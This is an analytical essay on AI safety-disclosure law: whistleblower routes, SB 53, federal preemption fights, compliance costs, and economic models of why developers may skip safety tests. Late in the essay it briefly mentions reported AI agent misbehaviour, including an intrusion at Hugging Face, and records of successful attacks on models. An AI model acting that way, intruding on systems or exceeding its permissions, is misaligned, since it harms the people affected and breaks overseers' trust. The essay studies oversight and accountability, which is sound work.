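The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report that the company made a false safety claim to investors. Some staff may therefore be best protected if they report a safety problem as a securities problem.

### Secrecy agreements and copied files

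OpenAI used to ask departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. In 2024 a researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares. Soon afterwards, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them didn't yet involve breaking any law.

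SB 53 now bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from filing protected reports. An SEC rule forbids any company to impede reports to the SEC about possible securities violations, and in January 2024 JPMorgan paid $18 million for asking clients to sign agreements that impeded such reports. A developer can still stop staff from giving trade secrets to the press. An employee's right to criticise a former employer in public depends mostly on what the employee signed.

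Employees who take files as proof risk legal liability themselves. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects them from liability under trade-secret law if they give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. It doesn't clearly protect them from claims for breach of contract or for accessing systems without permission.

Courts weigh several facts when an employee hands over company documents. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how the employee got the documents, who received them, what they contained, why she handed them over, what the employer's privacy policy said, and whether she could have preserved the evidence some other way. A tester who comes across the record of 30 successful attacks in her own work and gives the scores to the attorney general is in a much stronger position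 than one who downloads the whole evaluation database.

The prompts in such a record could help someone build a weapon, so she has good reason to leave them where they are. She could instead give the state the file's name, location and date. The attorney general can then demand that exact file, and the company will have trouble claiming it couldn't find it.

### A reporting law with larger fines

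SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show how developers respond to its penalties. American law on clinical trials has a much longer record. Since 2007, Congress has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day it is late, so after 100 days the possible fine exceeds SB 53's maximum for one violation.

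DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *The Lancet*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 1,722 (41%) on time and for 2,686 (64%) in total, and compliance had stopped improving by mid-2018. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021. It sent only a handful more over the next few years and had announced no fines by the end of 2024.

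These breaches were easy to find because sponsors have to register their trials, so anyone can look up which results are late. AI developers don't have to register their tests, so outsiders can't count the unreported ones. However, the trials law covers thousands of sponsors, many of them universities with little administrative help, and the study found that companies complied more often than other sponsors. SB 53 covers a few rich companies that journalists and attorneys general watch closely. These companies will probably publish the required documents on time, but the trials record is weak evidence about whether those documents will be accurate.

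### Federal attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, and success would remove some of the penalties in the table. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. The statement can't itself cancel a state law, and a court would have to agree with its reasoning.

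So far these efforts have influenced politicians more than judges. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast. A Utah bill similar to SB 53, which would also have let whistleblowers sue, failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The Justice Department has also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*. No court has struck down or suspended SB 53.

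Congress could override SB 53. A discussion draft released in June, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI model development for three years in exchange for audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million per day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the maximum rate, a developer that withheld a report for a full quarter could owe $92 million.

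The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both houses, and Lori Trahan's planned rewrite would leave stricter state laws in force. The original wording might have overridden SB 53's ban on false statements. Even if it had, California could have sued over the same statement under its Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 per violation.

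## What the duties cost and whether they discourage testing

Even a company that never breaches these duties has to pay for writing frameworks and reports, storing records, and legal review. The published estimates of these costs are small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. But a developer that must disclose whatever it finds may also decide not to run some tests, and no estimate includes those missing tests.

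### Published estimates

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. It expected the justice department to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. At that point, the bill still required yearly audits, and incident reports went to the attorney general.

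The best-known estimate for New York's RAISE Act comes from a critic, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he reports asking several AI models to read the bill and estimate the hours a developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the official rate of $100.61 an hour for lawyers, given in his earlier article *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000.

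The method is weak because it relies on a language model's guess about legal work, and outside lawyers can charge ten times that rate. Rinehart treats the wide spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. The estimate also covers the audits and detailed testing records that the bill then required, so complying with the amended Act should take fewer hours.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed European estimate of compliance costs. It compares them with the total investment needed to build a model, for two sizes of training run.

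| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside tests | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The internal figure assumes five extra staff, paid San Francisco salaries, for three months for the smaller model. It excludes the safety testing that developers already did. The Future Society based the estimate on a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other proposals then under negotiation, and used it to argue for tougher rules. The estimate doesn't cover incident reports or answers to regulators' questions, which have taken up much of developers' attention in 2026.

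Some estimates put the percentage much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the EU AI Act could raise the cost of an AI system by up to 17%, and another that it could add up to €400,000 for some types. The 17% figure is for an ordinary high-risk product that costs around €170,000 to build. Much of the compliance work costs the same whatever the size of the product, so it takes up a much larger share of a small firm's budget than of a frontier developer's. Even €400,000 would be only 0.02% of the €2 billion that The Future Society estimated for the largest model.

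According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. The business groups that wanted changes objected mostly to particular tasks. They considered quarterly summaries of risks from internal use unnecessary and wanted more time to investigate incidents before reporting them.

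Developers also complain about having to follow several sets of rules. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the California, New York and Illinois laws as a national standard and then bar states from regulating separately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group. Filing one set of forms would cost less, but most of the duties already overlap, so the saving would be small compared with the cost of training a model.

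Closer supervision would cost the public more. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. Fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover the cost.

### Storing records and reading them

Storing test records costs almost nothing. Suppose a developer runs an evaluation 50 times and gets 10,000 transcripts of 400 kilobytes from each run.

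- One run produces 4 gigabytes, so 50 runs produce 200 gigabytes.
- At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storage costs $4 a month.
- Over ten years, it costs $480.

Keeping three copies would cost $1,440. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its 2026 incidents. If each were 400 kilobytes, they would take up about 192 terabytes and cost roughly $460,000 to store for ten years. Saved copies of models take more space, but storing a 2-terabyte copy for ten years would cost only $4,800. The company would also have to guard those copies, which may cost more than storing them.

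Reading the records is far more expensive than storing them. A 400-kilobyte transcript is about as long as a short novel. If an investigator's search terms pick out 5% of the 500,000 transcripts and a lawyer skims each one for ten minutes, the review takes about 4,200 hours. At Rinehart's official rate, that costs about $419,000, nearly 900 times the price of storing all 500,000. Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the research organisation RAND studied eight large companies in 2012 and found that review accounted for about 73% of the companies' spending on producing electronic documents.

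AI models can now do much of the reading. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of Anthropic's transcripts in the search for incidents. But courts may not accept AI for every part of the work. A judge refused to let Meta use an AI tool on disputed privilege claims.

A developer can avoid much of the cost by storing test records separately from legal advice. Test transcripts aren't privileged, so nobody needs to review each one for privilege, though someone still has to check them for working attack methods before the company discloses them. A lawyer has to go line by line through emails and chats that mix engineering with legal advice.

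The cost of storage is a poor reason to delete an unfavorable result. A company that deletes one may want to save on legal review, or it may be worried about what the record would prove.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for ordinary products. They first argued that sellers would publish their results voluntarily if buyers knew they had tested, because buyers would take silence as a sign of bad news. The seller with the best unpublished results would gain by publishing them, then the seller with the next best, until only the seller with the worst stayed silent. This argument fails if buyers can't tell whether a seller has tested, because silence could then mean that it has no results.

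In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that, if testing is free, a seller will decline to test only when disclosure is mandatory. Without a disclosure rule, buyers expect every seller to have tested, so a seller gains nothing by staying ignorant. Under a mandatory disclosure rule, buyers infer that a silent seller has not tested and treat its product as average, which gives sellers a reason not to test.

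Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, assumed that testing is costly and considered whether the results had any use beyond changing the price. He concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they find, because sellers who can publish good news and hide the rest spend too much on testing. That conclusion assumes the buyer and seller know equally little at the start.

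*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat 2017) changed that assumption. In its example, a homeowner suspects that there is water under her house. If she would have to disclose a surveyor's report, she may decide not to hire a surveyor, because without a report buyers will assume her house is average. The owners with the most reason to investigate therefore have the strongest incentive not to. An AI developer whose early tests hint at a dangerous ability has a similar incentive to avoid further testing.

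They also point out that a seller's right to stay silent is worthless if a buyer can ask whether the seller got bad news and the law requires a truthful answer. Officials can ask an AI developer the same question by subpoena or through an EU request for information. Repealing SB 53's publication rules would therefore leave developers with much of their reason to avoid tests.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the fullest account of how disclosure duties affect testing. In its model, firms don't know at first how much harm their products do, and the cost of finding out varies from firm to firm. Buyers know only the range of possible harm. Without a duty to disclose, a firm publishes its result if the harm is lower than buyers would assume from its silence.

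A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a firm's profit is (10 − h)², where h is the harm buyers expect. This follows from the paper's example of a linear demand curve. The true harm is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so uninformed buyers expect 2.

With a duty to disclose, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so a silent firm earns 64. A firm that tests earns either 100 or 36, an average of 68, so testing is worth 4 to the firm.

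Suppose two-thirds of firms test without a duty. Half of the silent firms are then untested, and the other half are hiding a harm of 4. Buyers expect a harm of 3 from any silent firm, so such a firm earns 49. A firm that tests earns 100 after good news and 49 after bad news, an average of 74.5. Testing is therefore worth 25.5 to the firm, more than six times as much as before.

By the paper's formula, the information is worth at most 8 to society. In this example, the duty therefore leads to too little testing, while having no duty leads to too much, and firms hide every bad result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. They reach the same conclusion when firms are liable only for carelessness. But if a firm must compensate everyone its product harms, buyers no longer care about the risk, and the two rules have the same effect on testing.

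These models leave out several reasons why AI developers test. Firms in the 2010 model choose their safety measures before they learn the harm, so a bad result can't lead them to fix anything, whereas AI developers test largely to find things to fix. A test of hacking ability also shows how good an AI system is at programming, which customers pay for. The models also assume that buyers bear the harm. But a business customer may not care much whether a chatbot could help a stranger build a biological weapon, so publishing that result may cost the developer few sales.

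### A worked example

These figures are also invented. A test costs 1 and has a 0.2 chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw costs 10, and disclosing it costs 8, mostly in lost customers and lawsuits. A developer that leaves a flaw unfixed eventually pays 20 in liability.

| Choice | Expected cost if liability is 20 | Expected cost if liability is 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't test | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 |
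| Test, with no duty to disclose | 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 | 3 |
| Test, with a duty to disclose | 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 8) = 4.6 | 4.6 |

The duty changes the developer's decision only if liability is between 15 and 23. In that range, the developer would run the test if it could keep the result private, but doesn't run it under the duty. Below 15 it doesn't test under either rule, and above 23 it tests under both.

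The example assumes that a company pays the same for a flaw it never looked for as for one it knew about. Courts and juries usually treat the known flaw more harshly. If ignorance reduces the liability to 12, not testing costs only 2.4, and the developer skips the test even without a duty to disclose.

It also assumes that the developer obeys the law. Suppose it can fix the flaw quietly, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught and paying 4. Testing then costs 3.2, so the developer runs the test, fixes the flaw and hides the result. Users are safer than if it had never tested, although the public claim stays wrong. Enforcing only the disclosure duty more strictly could lead this developer not to test at all.

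### Evidence from environmental law

American environmental regulators have tried for three decades to keep companies looking for their own violations. Under a policy that took effect in 1996, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly (now within 21 days), and fixes it. The company still has to give up whatever it gained by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

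Companies have used the EPA's self-audit policy, but often for small matters. *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 study by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared the violations companies reported under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The self-reported violations were more likely to concern paperwork and less likely to concern emissions. The comparison can't show whether companies had few serious violations to report or chose not to report the serious ones.

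Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if they were offered immunity for doing so. In 2011 they found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Companies that volunteer to report may already be more careful than others, so the policy may not explain all of the improvement.

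The evidence for state laws that keep audit reports secret is weaker. Oregon passed the first in 1993, and more than 20 states followed with privilege or immunity laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers in 1998 and found no sign that these laws increased auditing. Companies already had a strong reason to audit. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of companies that audited said they wanted to find violations before inspectors did.

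Chemicals are the strongest example of companies not looking for risks in their products. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that American injury law rewards manufacturers for not studying long-term risks. A sick person has to prove that the chemical can cause the illness, which is nearly impossible if nobody has studied it. A manufacturer that does the research may produce evidence that can be used against it in court.

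The lack of safety data was consistent with that argument. In 1998 the EPA looked for basic safety tests on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in large amounts. It found a full set for 7% of them and none for 43%. American law required companies to report substantial risks they discovered, but it didn't generally require them to test. Until 2016 the EPA usually had to show that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order a test, and it had little evidence to do so. The missing tests don't prove that the reporting duty discouraged testing, because tests are expensive and some companies would have skipped them anyway.

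### AI developers since 2025

Some developers started publishing less, or later, in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. The average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though its criteria also changed.

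Disclosure duties are unlikely to be the main cause of the three events of spring 2025, because California did not enact SB 53 until that September. Competition is a better explanation. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an argument by the Act's sponsor, describes a company that tests for six months, loses customers to a rival that tests for three, and then cuts its own testing to three. Anthropic made a related argument for SB 53, warning that without it developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

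The record since SB 53 took effect is mixed. OpenAI left risk tiers out of its system cards, as a company might well do if it wanted to make fewer claims that could later be disproved, but OpenAI attributes the omission to using an older framework. A developer can also make a claim vaguer without running fewer tests, for example by replacing "stops 99% of attacks" with "highly effective safeguards". Readers then don't get the number, and the developer has less to correct if a later test goes badly.

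However, OpenAI now publishes reports of its agents' misbehaviour, and Anthropic has searched its own archives for incidents. Anthropic began its search just after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. This timing resembles the environmental findings, in which companies reported more about themselves when enforcement seemed close.

None of this measures the tests that developers decided not to run, since those leave no transcripts. If the duties discourage testing, they probably affect optional tests most. A large developer must run the assessments that its framework promises, but SB 53 doesn't require an engineer to follow up an odd result that falls outside the framework.

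### Requiring the test

The simplest way to stop companies from choosing ignorance is to require them to test. In the worked example, a penalty of just over 0.6 for skipping the test would be enough, because not testing would then cost more than 4.6. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if the government can fully control what firms investigate, but they doubt that it can. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

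AI abilities change so fast that a fixed list of tests would go out of date within months. SB 53 avoids this by relying on each large developer's own framework, but a developer can then reduce its duty to test by promising less. The EU Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to evaluate their models for systemic risks and keep their methods up to date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test.

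Letting companies choose their own tests can also limit what buyers learn. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) studied sellers who decide what to test and whether to publish the results. They found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a regulator could improve the information buyers get by raising the standard for a pass. A system card that reports only that a model stayed below the "high" threshold gives this kind of pass/fail result, so readers can't tell how close the model came to the threshold.

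Critics think mandatory testing would produce paperwork. Rinehart argues that the danger lies mainly in access to materials for weapons, and that the RAISE Act risked putting compliance ahead of safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill requiring safety assessments before release, partly because it applied strict standards to large models regardless of how people used them. Developers prefer disclosure requirements to detailed instructions. Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. However, in August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training, which shows that a developer may accept a duty to look for problems, at least when the risk has already embarrassed it.

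Since 2007, Europe has had a general duty to test chemicals, under which companies must register most of them with safety data before selling them in quantity. When German officials checked registrations for the highest-volume chemicals, about a third fell short of the requirements, so a duty to test also requires someone to check the tests.

### Lower penalties for prompt disclosure

A regulator can also reduce the cost of disclosure. In the worked example, cutting it from 8 to 4 lowers the cost of testing to 3.8, below the cost of not testing, so the company runs the test.

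SB 53 has no such discount. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error would punish companies acting in good faith. The final law didn't include this grace period.

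The EPA's policy rewards a company for reporting a problem before officials or anyone else finds it. The requested general right to correct would also help a company that said nothing until the attorney general contacted it, so it would do less to encourage testing.

For a large AI developer, even a good discount on fines might not change much. SB 53's fines are small next to the company's revenue, and a state regulator can't waive the larger costs of disclosure, which come from customers, investors and private lawsuits. A promise not to use a prompt report as evidence in private suits would be worth more to the company, but it would also take the best evidence away from anyone the flaw had hurt. The White House task force's idea of limiting liability for 12 months raises the same problem.

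A softer option is to delay disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat propose requiring sellers to disclose after the contract instead of before. Sellers then have more reason to investigate, and buyers still learn about the problem in time to deal with it. This suits house sales better than chatbot subscriptions, which customers can cancel the next month. Reporting confidentially to a regulator before telling the public, as with the Code's Model Reports, comes closer to the same effect, but users relying on the wrong claim may wait a long time for the correction.

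### Outside evaluators who hold the records

A company can't quietly delete or forget a result if someone else has a copy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. Such audits would also help buyers tell a firm that never tested from one hiding a bad result, which buyers in the economic models can't do.

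According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made developers publish the results of outside testers' assessments, how much access the testers got, and whether they could speak to the public or officials. The final law requires only a summary that mentions the extent to which outsiders took part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the final law also lacks the yearly audits in SB 1047. The July version included audits but delayed them to give the new auditing profession time to grow.

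Developers' strongest objection is that an evaluator with a library of working attacks on several companies' models would be a valuable target for hackers. The evaluator could instead hold the scores and a digital fingerprint of each transcript. The fingerprints would show if the developer later altered or deleted a transcript, without putting the attacks on another server. Cost is a weaker objection, given The Future Society's estimate of about €410,000 for outside tests of the largest model.

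An evaluator that depends on a developer for work may, too, accept a contract that keeps its findings secret. Developers can also decide not to hire an evaluator. In the worked example, when an evaluator keeps its own records, the developer can no longer fix the flaw quietly at a cost of 3.2. Testing would now cost it 4.6 and not testing would cost 4, so it doesn't test. Outside evaluators therefore work best when the law requires the evaluation.

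### Liability for what a company should have known

Courts can reduce the incentive to avoid testing by treating a company as if it had run the tests a careful company would have run. American courts already do this to some extent. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held makers of asbestos insulation to the standard of an expert, which included a duty to test their products. A developer that never tested the medical advice its chatbot gives teenagers could face the same argument.

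Wagner proposed a stronger version for chemicals, in which courts would presume that a product caused the harm if its manufacturer hadn't done basic safety research. The manufacturer would then have to prove otherwise. The EU's new product liability rules create a similar presumption when a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, but they don't expressly penalize a company for never creating the evidence.

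In the worked example, raising the liability for an unfixed flaw from 20 to 30 makes the developer test despite the duty to disclose. The state doesn't have to decide in advance which tests are right, but a court later has the difficult job of deciding what a careful developer would have tested two years earlier, when the field had no settled standards. During the SB 53 debate, business groups complained that researchers often disagree about which actions create a risk. They also wanted the law to state that a developer isn't responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially changed.

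Liability does least to encourage testing for the risks that SB 53 covers, because a catastrophe could cause more damage than a developer can pay for. If a flaw would cause harm of 1,000 but the company could pay only 20, it faces the same costs as in the first column of the table and skips the test. For medical advice or consumer fraud, where a large developer can usually afford the damages, the threat of liability is much more likely to keep it testing.
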